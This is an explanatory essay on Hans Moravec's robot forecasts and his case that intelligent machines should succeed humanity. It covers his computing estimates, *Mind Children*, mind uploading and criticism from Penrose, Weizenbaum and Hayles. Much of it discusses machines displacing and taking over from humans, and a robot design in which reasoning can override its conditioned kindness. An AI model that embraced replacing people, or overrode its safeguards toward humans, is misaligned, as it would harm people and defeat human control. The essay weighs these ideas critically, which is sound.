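# Hans Moravec's case for robots as humanity's successors

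## Who Hans Moravec is and why he expected human-level robots

Hans Moravec is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. In two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in related essays, he argued that robots would match human intelligence within a few decades and then far exceed it. He thought people should regard such machines as their offspring and could accept being outgrown by them. In this debate, "succession" means that machines take over humanity's leading place in the world, whether or not humans survive. "Successionism" is the view that this would be good or acceptable, not just likely. Moravec came to this view as a working engineer, and his forecast grew out of trouble he had with one robot.

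Moravec was born in 1948 and built his first robot at ten, from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to his curriculum vitae, Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*. He joined Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971, where his doctoral project was the Stanford Cart, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera and a large computer steering it by remote control. The Cart used stereoscopic views to locate obstacles and drove around them. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) recalled that it took about five hours to cover 30 metres and called its performance sluglike. He received his doctorate in 1980, moved to Carnegie Mellon and ran its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. His best-known technical idea from those years is a map that divides the space around a robot into cells and combines noisy sensor readings until each cell looks either empty or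 occupied. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes vision-guided vehicles for industry.

The Cart was slow because seeing takes an enormous amount of computation. Each camera image had a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to go through every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, the preface to *Robot* (Moravec, 1998). Human vision does far more in a tenth of a second. John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder and Moravec's thesis adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec came to think that the computers were too slow by a factor of about a million.

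### The forecast of 1978

Moravec made that case in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), published in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. He measured the gap between the brain and the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, in two ways. One used vision. The eye takes in about ten images a second, and he estimated that the visual part of the brain is deep enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each of them. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one, which gives a ratio of 1.6 million. He cut this to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

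Moravec's other way of comparing the brain with a computer was to count changes of state. If the brain has 40 billion neurons, and each can fire or stay silent every thousandth of a second, it generates up to 40 trillion bits a second. He estimated that the PDP-10 generated about 8.5 million bits a second. He called the ratio "about a million", although his figures give nearly five million.

Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take a million computers almost as powerful as a PDP-10. Each cost about $1,000 in parts, so a million dollars bought a thousand. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that by about 1988 a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain. If software kept pace, he thought, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear.

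### From the retina to the brain

In the 1980s Moravec looked for firmer ground and found it in the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Its layers of cells detect edges and motion, and robot-vision programs do the same job, so he could ask how much computing equals a known piece of nervous tissue. In *Rise of the Robots*, his article of 1999, Moravec spelled out the sum. The retina reports on about a million small regions ten times a second, and an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection:

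$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 100 = 1 \text{ billion instructions per second}$$

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to ten thousand retinas, or ten trillion operations a second. He judged that the average computer of the day fell short of people by a factor of a million in perception, movement and common sense. For most of the century, he wrote, machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubled about every two years. At that rate, the millionfold gap would close in forty years, around 2031. Moravec himself gave a looser forecast, writing that hardware should match human intelligence in "less than fifty years".

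The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. In 1991 he scaled by the number of neurons, but by the late 1990s he was scaling by size, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, which gives 75 trillion instructions a second, and he rounded this to 100 trillion. He called the extrapolation "risky" and meant it to serve only until somebody had a better one.

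Errors in the brain estimate matter less than they seem to. When computing power grows a thousandfold in twenty years, a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years, and even a thousandfold error moves it by only twenty. The forecast depends far more on whether that growth continues and whether powerful enough hardware is all, or nearly all, that a mind requires.

Moravec offered an argument and a test for the second of these. He assumed that minds arise entirely from physical law and that computers can simulate physical law. If he was wrong, researchers would eventually find an animal or human skill that robots could not acquire even with computing power to match the whole brain. He saw no sign of such a skill. This is a reply to people who think brains contain a special ingredient, but not quite to McCarthy, who thought that machines could have minds and that nobody yet knew how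 to write the program.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec proposed developing robot software by copying evolution. Natural intelligence grew in small steps through a chain of animals, each able to survive, and he thought robots could progress the same way without any grand theory. Moravec (1990) drew on this analogy in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* to argue that solving the control and perception problems of a mobile machine one at a time is among the best ways to reach general AI. The commercial product would be the universal robot, a general-purpose machine that would do for physical work what the personal computer does for data, and sales of each generation would pay for the next.

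Moravec set out the timetable in 1991 and added figures for processing power in *The Age of Robots* (1993). The table shows those figures, given in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), beside his revised figures of 1999.

| Generation | Dates | 1993 figure (MIPS) | 1999 figure (MIPS) | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 (reptile) | 5,000 (lizard) | Moves, sees and handles objects under fixed programs |
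| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 (mammal) | 100,000 (mouse) | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 (primate) | 5,000,000 (monkey) | Simulates the world and rehearses |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (human) | 100,000,000 (his brain estimate) | Reasons |

The 1993 figure for the fourth generation is strange because three million MIPS, or three trillion instructions a second, is less than a third of the ten trillion that Moravec assigned to the brain in the same essay.

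Moravec illustrated four generations of robots with the example of one cooking beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. The first-generation robot keeps hitting its elbow on a cabinet until somebody rewrites its program. The second-generation program includes several ways of doing each step, each with a number that sets how likely the robot is to choose it. A "pain" routine lowers the number after a collision and a "pleasure" routine raises it after a success, so the robot gradually switches to its other hand. The third generation runs a simulation of the kitchen and itself, so it can make all its mistakes there and cook properly the first time. The fourth combines that simulation with a reasoning program. Reasoning programs had always failed on raw camera data, but the simulator would supply them with clear facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop. The resulting robot would have most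 human abilities.

### How the dates moved

Moravec kept a fairly honest record of his forecasts. In a 1978 article he wanted a crash program costing billions that might produce one humanlike machine in ten years. In updates of the article, he predicted human competence in twenty years, on computers costing several million dollars. In *Mind Children* he predicted it in forty years (2028) on $10,000 personal computers, and in *Robot* in forty years (2038) on $1,000 computers. Looking back in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) dated the hardware to 2020 or 2030 for *Mind Children* and about 2030 for *Robot*.

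Between the two books, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the expected price of a matching computer to a tenth. At his old growth rate for computing, those changes alone would have delayed his predicted date by thirteen years. The delay was only ten years because computing had sped up in the 1990s.

The ten-year forecast failed because the computers AI researchers used stayed at about one MIPS until 1990. Prices fell, but nobody bought the researchers a giant computer. They moved from shared mainframes to minicomputers and then to workstations, choosing cheaper machines over more powerful ones. After 1990 computing power climbed quickly, and robots began to travel through hallways and drive on highways.

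Moravec admitted that *Mind Children* had clearly missed on one near-term forecast, the arrival of household and utility robots. Several small companies had sold security, cleaning and transport robots in the 1980s, but customers lost interest and the companies fizzled. "But, this time for sure!" he wrote in 1998, and promised self-guiding factory vehicles by about 2000, small home vacuum robots by 2005 and universal robots by 2010. He added that his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run. A few years later his Carnegie Mellon University home page, *Hans Moravec*, forecast mass-market utility robots before 2010 and fully intelligent ones before 2050.

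The stages have also come in a different order than Moravec expected. By 2026 the machines nearest to human ability are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, which write software and solve hard mathematical problems without a body. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and cook is still not an ordinary product. Moravec's explanation for this has held up well. He argued that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on seeing and moving and very little time on abstract thought, so abstract thought is easier to copy. Other writers named the observation Moravec's paradox. He also expected an AI industry to keep perfecting reasoning alongside the robots, but he thought its programs would have no common sense until robots gave them a model of the physical world. Text turned out to supply a good deal of that common sense.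 If machines do displace people, they may displace desk workers first, whereas he expected them to start in factories and warehouses.

### Displacement, treatment and acceptance

The forecast of human-level robots does not by itself imply anything about human welfare. Moravec also claimed that machines will displace humans, first from work and then from the leading place in the world, that they will treat humans well, and that the displacement is acceptable. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Someone could accept the first and dread displacement, or accept the first two and still regret being sidelined.

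The prediction that machines will succeed humans is older than robotics. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler wrote that people were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". In a longer extract on the blog Rough Type, he expects humans to become "the inferior race" and to look up to machines free of jealousy and avarice. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he later worked the idea into his satirical novel *Erewhon*. He did not estimate when machines would surpass humans.

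In 1978 Moravec made an economic argument that machines would displace humans. Machines as clever as people would be cheaper to make and maintain, could work tirelessly where keeping humans alive is expensive, especially in space, and could redesign themselves. Space communities with more machines per person would grow faster than others, and humans in them would be "a parasitic drag". In the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He wrote that "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made, homo sapiens will simply be outclassed."

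Moravec wrote little in the 1978 essay about how the machines would treat people. He suggested that a machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" take along everything humans consider important, including the information in their minds and genes. Living humans could then be reconstituted if a suitable occasion ever arose. This is a modest guess about the machines' self-interest, since it covers preserving information about people but not protecting those still alive. His later writings mainly added the idea that machines raised in human culture would share human goals, and a scheme of laws to bind robots on Earth.

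Moravec argued hardest for accepting robots as humanity's successors. Everyone dies anyway, he reasoned, and people can hope for immortality only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see that culture become as capable as possible. He thought trying to hold it back would be "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", because a deadly virus, an asteroid or an invader would come sooner or later, and more competent offspring would cope better. These dangers are a good reason to want capable machines, but a weaker reason to be content with a world almost without people, unless one already agrees that the survival of the culture matters more than the survival of the people who made it.

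Moravec offered "the egomaniacs among us" an alternative, which was to keep up with the machines by uploading. This means copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person continues there. In his account, a surgeon, probably a machine, replaces the brain clump by clump with simulations while the patient stays awake and checks that each one behaves like the original. The uploaded person can then think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies and travel by radio. Uploaded people could also swap memories and skills, and since others would usually have better ones to offer, Moravec expected a "gradual erosion of individuality" and the growth of a single community mind.

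## Mind Children (1988): machines as the heirs of human culture

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec gave a biological reason for expecting machines to surpass people, whereas his reasons in 1978 had been mainly economic. He described humans as carrying two inheritances, one genetic and one cultural, and argued that machines would soon carry the cultural one by themselves. He called these machines "mind children", since they descend from human culture and not from human genes. He had presented the idea in September 1987 in *Human Culture* (1987), a paper for a Los Alamos workshop on artificial life, the attempt to build systems that behave like living things.

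### Two heredities

Moravec did not set out his argument formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Human beings have two heredities. One is genetic. The other is cultural, and consists of everything people learn from one another and keep in brains, libraries and computers.
2. Culture evolves much faster than genes.
3. More and more of culture exists outside human bodies, and machines do more and more of the work of keeping it going.
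4. Machines will eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next.
5. From that point human DNA has no part in carrying culture forward.
6. People should welcome this, because mind and culture matter more than the biology that produced them, and because individuals can go along by moving their own minds into machines.

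The argument is description or forecast up to DNA's loss of its role, but the claim that people should welcome that loss is a value judgement and needs separate support.

The case that culture advances faster than biological evolution is strong. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, described human DNA as a tape holding about a billion well-chosen bits. Evolution accumulated them over at least three billion years by discarding its many failures and copying its few successes, and each experiment required growing a new body. Learning doesn't, since a brain can try many things in one lifetime by changing the connections between its cells. Animals that learn by example can spread a discovery without waiting for a birth. Language speeds this up, and foresight lets a creature reject a bad plan before acting on it. With printing and then computers, he thought, technical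 society had begun to rediscover in years what took biology millions of years.

In a more recent preprint, Waring and Wood similarly argue that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture, partly because culture lets people adapt faster. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," Wood said in a statement quoted by Nautilus. But they compare the shift to the joining of single cells into animals, or insects into colonies, so people would still exist as parts of something larger.

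The harder claim is that machines could sustain culture without people. Moravec granted that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings". A library holds a great deal of culture but cannot use or repair any of it. Machines would have to mine, manufacture and invent as well as remember, so the argument depends heavily on Moravec's forecast of human-level robots within fifty years.

### Genetic takeover

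Moravec took the term "genetic takeover" from A. G. Cairns-Smith, a chemist at Glasgow who worked on the origin of life. Living cells need proteins to copy their DNA and DNA to make their proteins, and it is hard to see how such a system could have started all at once. In 1966 Cairns-Smith proposed that evolution began with something simpler, clay crystals. A growing crystal copies some of the irregularities in its structure, so the pattern can pass to pieces that break off. In theory clay could hold information about as densely as DNA.

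Some patterns would spread better than others. If one happened to promote an organic coating that protected the clay, clays with that pattern would last longer and leave more copies. Over a very long time, their descendants might produce elaborate organic molecules. Eventually some of these molecules would copy themselves better than the clay did and replace it.

For a while, then, a single organism had two kinds of heritable material, as the website *The Origin of Life* explains. Cairns-Smith used the phrase as the title of a book in 1982. Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, an essay that expects culture to replace genes, lists both that book and Moravec's workshop paper as references. According to *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a web page on the chemist's appearances in popular science, Moravec gave him pages 3 and 4 of *Mind Children*. The two cases line up like this:

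| | Origin of life | Human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Old carrier of heredity | Clay crystals | DNA |
| New carrier | Organic molecules | Culture, in brains, books and machines |
| Overlap | Organisms with both | Humans, who need both |
| Takeover complete | Molecules copy themselves without clay | Machines reproduce and improve without humans |

The comparison is most useful for showing that a takeover needs no rebellion. In Cairns-Smith's story, clays acquired organic molecules because the molecules helped the clays spread. People likewise build machines because machines help them. A helper can gradually replace those it helps through a long series of changes, each of which benefits them.

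Cairns-Smith's theory never won general acceptance, but this does little harm to Moravec's argument, which needs only the possibility that heredity can change its material. *The Origin of Life* judges earlier takeovers likely even if the clay theory is wrong. However, the idea of a takeover does not determine what happens to the old carrier of heredity. On the leading account of early life, DNA took over from a related molecule, RNA, as the store of genetic information, and RNA still does essential work in every cell. If life began in clay, on the other hand, no modern organism seems to carry any of the information the clay held.

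Some evolutionary theorists deny that culture could ever get free of genes. Genes shape the brains that take up culture, so a culture that made its carriers leave fewer children would favour genes for resisting it. In this sense genes keep culture on a leash. The blog post *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* discusses a paper that reaches this conclusion using the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. On Cairns-Smith's model, though, the leash holds only while culture needs human brains, just as clay could have constrained organic molecules only until they could be copied without it. The theorists may well be right about every human society so far and still be wrong about a society of machines.

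### Swept away, but not into oblivion

Moravec opens the prologue of *Mind Children* by darkly joking that genes, after billions of years in an arms race with one another, have finally outsmarted themselves and produced a weapon that will defeat winners and losers alike. He does not mean the hydrogen bomb, which he says would only delay a much more interesting end. He predicts "not oblivion" but a future best described as "postbiological" or even "supernatural", in which the human race "has been swept away by the tide of cultural change" and usurped by its own artificial offspring.

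Moravec's phrase "not oblivion" is easier to understand in contrast to nuclear war, which might leave nothing behind, because in the future he describes something survives. But the sentence does not promise that human beings survive, and the next one makes it fairly clear that they do not, at least as the leading species. Moravec also describes the machines in conflicting terms, as usurpers, who take what belongs to someone else, and as children, who inherit it. He calls them progeny and compares them to newborns in need of "parental care", which makes succession look like an ordinary change of generations. Unlike human parents, though, humanity as a whole was not bound to die out.

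In the prologue, Moravec extends the family comparison. He predicts that people will benefit from the machines' labour for a time, but that the machines, like natural children, will then leave to seek their own fortunes while humanity quietly fades away like an aged parent. He argues that very little need be lost, because the machines will be able to remember almost everything about people, perhaps even the workings of individual minds, and will benefit from doing so. As in 1978, he promises that people will be remembered, though not that they will be looked after.

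Not every early reader took the book this way. Kirkus Reviews (1988) said that the robots "won't take over" and that Moravec favoured symbiosis, with robot proxies working at a distance, computerised glasses and robotic copies of people's minds. All of these are in the book, but this reading is hard to reconcile with a prologue in which the human race has been swept away.

Moravec's most specific account of how machines might come to treat people well concerned household robots. *After Life* explained how the success and trouble signals that condition a robot to avoid collisions could also teach it manners. An owner could train it by saying "good" or "bad". More advanced robots would also simulate the people around them and, roughly, their states of mind. If one module produced a trouble signal whenever a simulated person was in distress, the robot would learn "to act in a kindly manner".

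This could work as long as someone installs the module and no one removes it. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to install it, since customers would return an unkind robot, but machines that design their own successors have no such customers. Moravec also thought the robot's reasoning should be able to override its conditioned instincts in exceptional circumstances, and kindness is one of those instincts in this design. He does not explain in the article what would stop a much more intelligent machine from treating all circumstances as exceptional.

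In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, the poet and novelist Leithauser (1989) discussed a related passage from the book, in which a large, dangerous robot receives a pain signal when humans are near and so becomes shy of them. He objected that Moravec first puts "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks and then drops the marks, as if a robot's pain were plainly the same as a person's. He also thought Moravec gave too little space to the darker psychological and moral side of his vision.

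At the end of the book, Moravec borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution as a blind watchmaker. He writes that humans have acquired partial sight and can choose to guide the watchmaker's hand, and he proposes guiding it toward "further improved vision". Anyone who shares that goal has a reason to want cleverer successors, however those successors treat their predecessors. In 1988, Moravec treated kindness as something engineers could build into servants, but he did not rest the case for succession on it.

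### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec wanted to take part in this future himself. He wrote in *After Life* that a long life loses much of its point if people must spend it listening to superintelligent machines describe their discoveries in "baby-talk". He first considered improving the human body but found the options poor. Genetic engineers might design better brains, but these would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures and tolerates radiation badly. Neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer parts in the 1980s already switched billions of times. A genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons might transplant a brain into a robot body, but the person would keep the same limited brain, so Moravec looked for a way to get the mind out of it.

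His solution is an operation on a conscious patient, which he first described in 1978 and now set out in detail. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places on the brain a hand covered in microscopic instruments. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimetres and record the signals between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains work to write a program that models the layer, then runs it on a computer beside the bed. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon tunes it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

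The patient then tests the program by pressing a button. While it is pressed, electrodes in the hand replace the layer's own signals with the program's, and the patient should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer, whose output no longer reaches anything, and moves down to the next. At the end the skull is empty, and the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient wakes in a new body of the style, colour and material they prefer.

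Moravec also offered gentler routes. In one that Leithauser describes, a person wears a small recording device for years, and its data become the memory of a new intellect. In another, a computer monitors the corpus callosum, the cable of nerves between the two halves of the brain, until it has a model of the person's thinking. The computer then begins to add its own messages, and as the brain ages, it takes over the functions that fail.

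Whether the patient survives depends on what a person is. On what Moravec calls the *body-identity* view, a person is the particular stuff of a living body, so the patient dies on the table and a copy walks away. Moravec holds the *pattern-identity* view, on which a person is the pattern and process at work in the head and body, and survives as long as that process continues. He argues that people already survive a change of material in ordinary life, because the body replaces its atoms all the time. By middle age most of those present at birth have gone, yet nobody concludes that the person has died.

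The idea went back to his schooldays. In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Platt (1995) recounts Moravec's argument with another student who maintained that no machine could be truly human. Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with manufactured parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear.

Moravec's argument from atoms doesn't prove as much as he needs it to, because a neuron with new atoms is still a neuron, whereas the surgeon replaces neurons with a program. His example of replacing one neuron at a time is better, because a doubter has to say where the change happens. But the doubter could fairly answer that some changes have no sharp boundary, just as a man can go bald without any single hair making the difference.

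Copying is a harder problem for the pattern view. The program that runs the new body could run on several machines at once, and Moravec accepts that each copy would be a thinking, feeling version of the patient. The copies would differ from each other within seconds. If they are different people, it is hard to see how they can all be the original patient. The gradual operation hides this difficulty because it produces only one survivor. A defender can reply, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that what matters in survival is a suitable continuation of one's mental life, not strict identity. Moravec's attitude seems close to this, since he was content to rely on backup copies.

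Uploading matters to the case for succession because it lets people who fear being left behind become heirs themselves. Without it, machines would replace them, and the best they could hope for is to be proud of their successors. Uploading also removes one strong motive for resistance, since people who expect to become machines have less reason to hold them back.

The offer has two weaknesses. The surgeon is a robot that understands neuroscience better than any human, so machines able to outdo people exist before people can join them. Humans would also need the machines' cooperation to join them, so the argument still depends on whether the machines will be kind.

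The other weakness is what happens to the people who do join. A mind running a thousand times faster would soon need to alter its sense of boredom and add memory, since a month of events would feel like most of a century. Minds would also swap memories and skills, as Moravec had foreseen in 1978, to such an extent that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Moravec found this attractive and compared it to the way sexual reproduction shuffles genes into temporary combinations. He wanted to include dolphins, elephants and whales too. But a person who uploads to avoid disappearing might reasonably doubt that they would survive this.

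### Roger Penrose and the fading patient

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, under the title *Matter Over Mind*. He had recently published *The Emperor's New Mind*, which argues that conscious thought involves something no computer can reproduce. His main philosophical complaint was that Moravec never told readers that his view of the mind was controversial. Moravec assumed what Penrose called strong AI, the view that the brain is in effect a computer and that any sufficiently elaborate computation produces consciousness, whether it is performed by a brain or by a system of cogs and wheels.

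Penrose contrasted this with two other views. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might simulate everything a brain does without being aware of anything. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that he did not object to transistors as such. He argued that specific biological processes in brains cause consciousness, so any other conscious system must have the relevant causal powers. Penrose himself went further. He thought that conscious brains use physical processes that no computer can even simulate.

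The three views lead to different futures. If Penrose is right, computers never achieve genuine understanding, and people go on guiding and motivating society. If strong AI is right, Penrose conceded, people will eventually have to face something like Moravec's picture, though perhaps not within forty years. If Searle is right, the future could be bleak. Machines could surpass people and take over without feeling anything, and people who had given up their bodies to join them would have handed the planet to "insentient robots". The claim that people should welcome succession therefore depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious, since otherwise human culture would continue with nobody there to experience it. Moravec expected that they would be. He saw the beginnings of awareness in a robot's internal model of the world and believed it would grow into consciousness comparable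 with that of humans.

Penrose called the brain operation horrific. He argued that parts of the cortex work so subtly that a patient might not notice when a small piece stopped working. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice anything. The patient could gradually lose awareness without ever pressing the button to object, whatever the computer went on to do.

Moravec could have replied that the operation never leaves a gap, although this reply is reconstructed from his description. The program sends the rest of the brain the same signals that the missing tissue would have sent, so if the match is good enough, the remaining brain has no loss to overlook. The patient's thoughts and words stay the same, including what the patient says about being aware. Anyone who maintains that awareness is fading nonetheless must accept that a person can be sincerely and completely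 wrong about their own experience without any fault in their reasoning.

That is uncomfortable to accept, though not impossible. The reply also shows that the button can establish little, because if the program reproduces every signal, the patient will report no difference whether or not awareness survives. Penrose's argument also fits Searle's view better than his own. If brains do something that computers cannot simulate, the program's signals should drift away from the tissue's, and the discrepancies should appear on the surgeon's screen, so the patient could keep the rest of his or her brain.

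Moravec answered Penrose in a letter that an American library association printed in 1992 as *Letter from Moravec to Penrose*. In 1995 he reviewed Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind*, under the title *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*. In 1999 he wrote to The New York Review of Books about Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil. His letter addressed Searle's best-known thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols and so produces sensible Chinese replies. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Moravec (1999) held that meaning can exist in "mere patterns". The reply is consistent with pattern identity, but it mostly restates the disagreement, since Searle denied that patterns are enough.

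Penrose also thought Moravec failed to separate established science from speculation, and he disliked the claim that robots had reached the level of spiders. He argued that a general-purpose computer that could do what a spider does would have to be vastly superior to a spider in other respects, so "equivalence" was the wrong word. He was also alarmed by how calmly Moravec contemplated evolution among computer programs outside human control. Biological natural selection has had billions of years to become stable, and Penrose saw no reason to trust a new version of it running in computers.

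### Joseph Weizenbaum and the comparison with *Mein Kampf*

The harshest recorded remark about *Mind Children*, supposedly made by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, is that the book is as dangerous as Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The earliest source appears to be Platt's article of October 1995, which attributes the view to Weizenbaum without quoting him directly or giving a place or date. Weizenbaum does not seem to have published the comparison himself, so it is best treated as a reported opinion, not a quotation.

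A similar remark is better documented. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Pörksen (2023) published in English an interview he conducted with Weizenbaum in 1998 and first printed in German in 2000. Pörksen asked Weizenbaum why he had drawn on the crimes of the Nazis when he accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". Weizenbaum did not withdraw the phrase. He was born to Jewish parents in 1923 and fled Germany in 1936, and he said it was unsurprising that he of all people would think of the analogy. He became famous for ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and then spent decades criticising his own field.

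Weizenbaum worried about what Moravec's idea was already doing to people. He thought superior robots were a distant prospect at most, and saw little use in arguing about whether anyone could build them. He argued that describing people as information-processing machines that a robot can replace destroys reverence for human beings and makes their possible end seem bearable, much as Nazi propaganda made murder easier by portraying Jews as vermin. He was careful to say that Moravec was no Nazi. But he also saw a likeness between Moravec's vision and the Nazi dream of a perfect new man, except that in Moravec's version humans have disappeared by the time perfection arrives.

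Pörksen countered that people have always compared bodies to machines and that calling the heart a pump does no harm. Weizenbaum agreed that science needs such metaphors but objected to the words "nothing more than", as in the claim that the brain is nothing more than a meat machine. That phrase comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Weizenbaum often conflated with Moravec.

The analogy is unfair as a comparison of intentions. Nazi propaganda described some people as less than human so that others could kill them. Moravec applied the same description to everyone, including himself, called for no violence and saw becoming a machine as an improvement. Weizenbaum also said that Moravec despised the body. That is too strong, since Moravec gives his uploaded patient a new body, but it has some basis, because he wrote in the prologue of freeing human thought from "bondage to a mortal body".

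The criticism is better as a warning about language. Moravec cheerfully describes the end of humanity's biological line as DNA finding itself "out of a job". It is a good joke, and it makes the loss harder to feel. One could defend Moravec by arguing that he accepted the machine description because he valued minds and wanted to rescue them from death. He might even have said that contempt for people lies in telling them to accept dying.

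Weizenbaum separately argued that each human being is the product of a personal history, so a machine, with a different history, could never be human. This is plausible for robots, and Moravec could have agreed, because he claimed only that they would be humanity's offspring. The argument works less well against uploading, because the patient on the operating table has a human history, remembers it and never loses the train of thought.

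### N. Katherine Hayles on bodies

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that her book began with Moravec's surgery scene, which struck her as a nightmare. She could not understand how someone so obviously intelligent could believe that a mind could leave its body, or that it would remain unchanged in a completely different medium.

Hayles traced how people came to regard a person as a pattern that could move from flesh to silicon. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined information in terms of the probability of a message, regardless of its meaning or the material that carries it, which was sensible for designing telephone systems. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, then extended the definition to living things. In time people came to think of information as something that flows between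 bodies but has no body itself, which made it easier to think of a person as a pattern too. Hayles replied that information always exists in some material form, and that the human body gives human thought its character.

Her history explains why pattern identity came to seem obvious, but it does not show that the view is false, since true beliefs have histories too. Moravec could also say that he never imagined a mind without matter, because the uploaded patient runs on a computer and gets a new body. In the essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he took a position closer to Hayles's, arguing that a human mind cut off from all bodily sensation would soon go wrong and that an uploaded mind would need at least a simulated body.

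Moravec also did not think that uploaded minds would stay as they were. The patient in *After Life* wakes up unchanged but changes almost at once, partly by tinkering with his or her own program. This answers Hayles's objection as she worded it but rather strengthens her underlying point. If a mind outside its human body soon has a different sense of time, other people's memories and no settled boundary, then the body did a good deal to hold the person together.

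Hayles also noticed that Moravec's patient is an old-fashioned hero, an independent individual who owns himself and chooses immortality. That description fits the patient well on the day of the operation, but not in the later stages, when minds merge and separate and the individual matters less and less. Moravec wins readers over with the independent patient, but he expects the later state to be the lasting one.

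### Does the survival of culture make up for the loss of people?

Even if machines do carry human culture on their own, it does not follow that losing its human carriers is acceptable. If a disease killed everyone in a small nation, a neighbouring people who had learned its language might go on singing its songs and adding to its literature. The neighbours would have saved something valuable, but the people of that nation would still be dead.

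Moravec might object that his story has no plague in it. He compares humanity to an aged parent fading away, so perhaps each generation lives in comfort and has fewer children than the last. Few people think a couple wrongs anyone by choosing to have no children. This is a good reply if people really do choose. But a population can also shrink because it has lost its land and livelihood, and the image of the ageing parent fits both cases equally well.

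Moravec's best answer is that the machines would be people too, in the sense that matters. If they are conscious and live well, human culture has new carriers who care about it, and the world is not empty. His dispute with Penrose and Searle over machine consciousness therefore has moral as well as technical importance. Still, the machines' happiness would not automatically make up for what humans lose. A landlord who evicts one family and moves in a happier one may raise the total happiness in the building, but the first family still has a complaint.

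The biological framing makes that complaint easy to miss. Moravec once remarked that he had "no loyalty to DNA", and Leithauser took the phrase for his title. Hardly anyone is loyal to DNA, though most people are loyal to other people. Neither genes nor culture passes a person on, so an argument based only on what is inherited leaves people out. Moravec saw this more clearly than his critics allowed. He complained that genes survive death in children and relatives, while too much of a person's hard-won mental life is lost. His remedy was uploading, so the book's moral case depends much more on uploading than on the genetic takeover. Uploading helps only people who want it and can get it, and it eventually blends them with everybody else.

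Leithauser doubted even that human culture would survive. He suggested that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct", because mortality shapes human life so deeply that a deathless being may not be human. He argued that readers can connect with *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* centuries later because they share the characters' helplessness in the face of death. Moravec could point out that culture has often outlived the conditions that produced it, and that modern readers follow *Gilgamesh* without believing in its gods. But unlike Moravec's machines, those readers still expect to die, as Gilgamesh did.

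## Robot servants under human law and free machines in space (1991 to 1994)

*Mind Children* offered people who did not upload their minds little more than a place in the machines' memories. In a few lines of *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec sketched how such people might live. *The Age of Robots*, written in June 1993, expanded the sketch into a plan with taxes, laws and a rule about who has to leave the planet. The essay appeared in April 1994 in the proceedings of the first conference of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits.

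### "A worthy successor"

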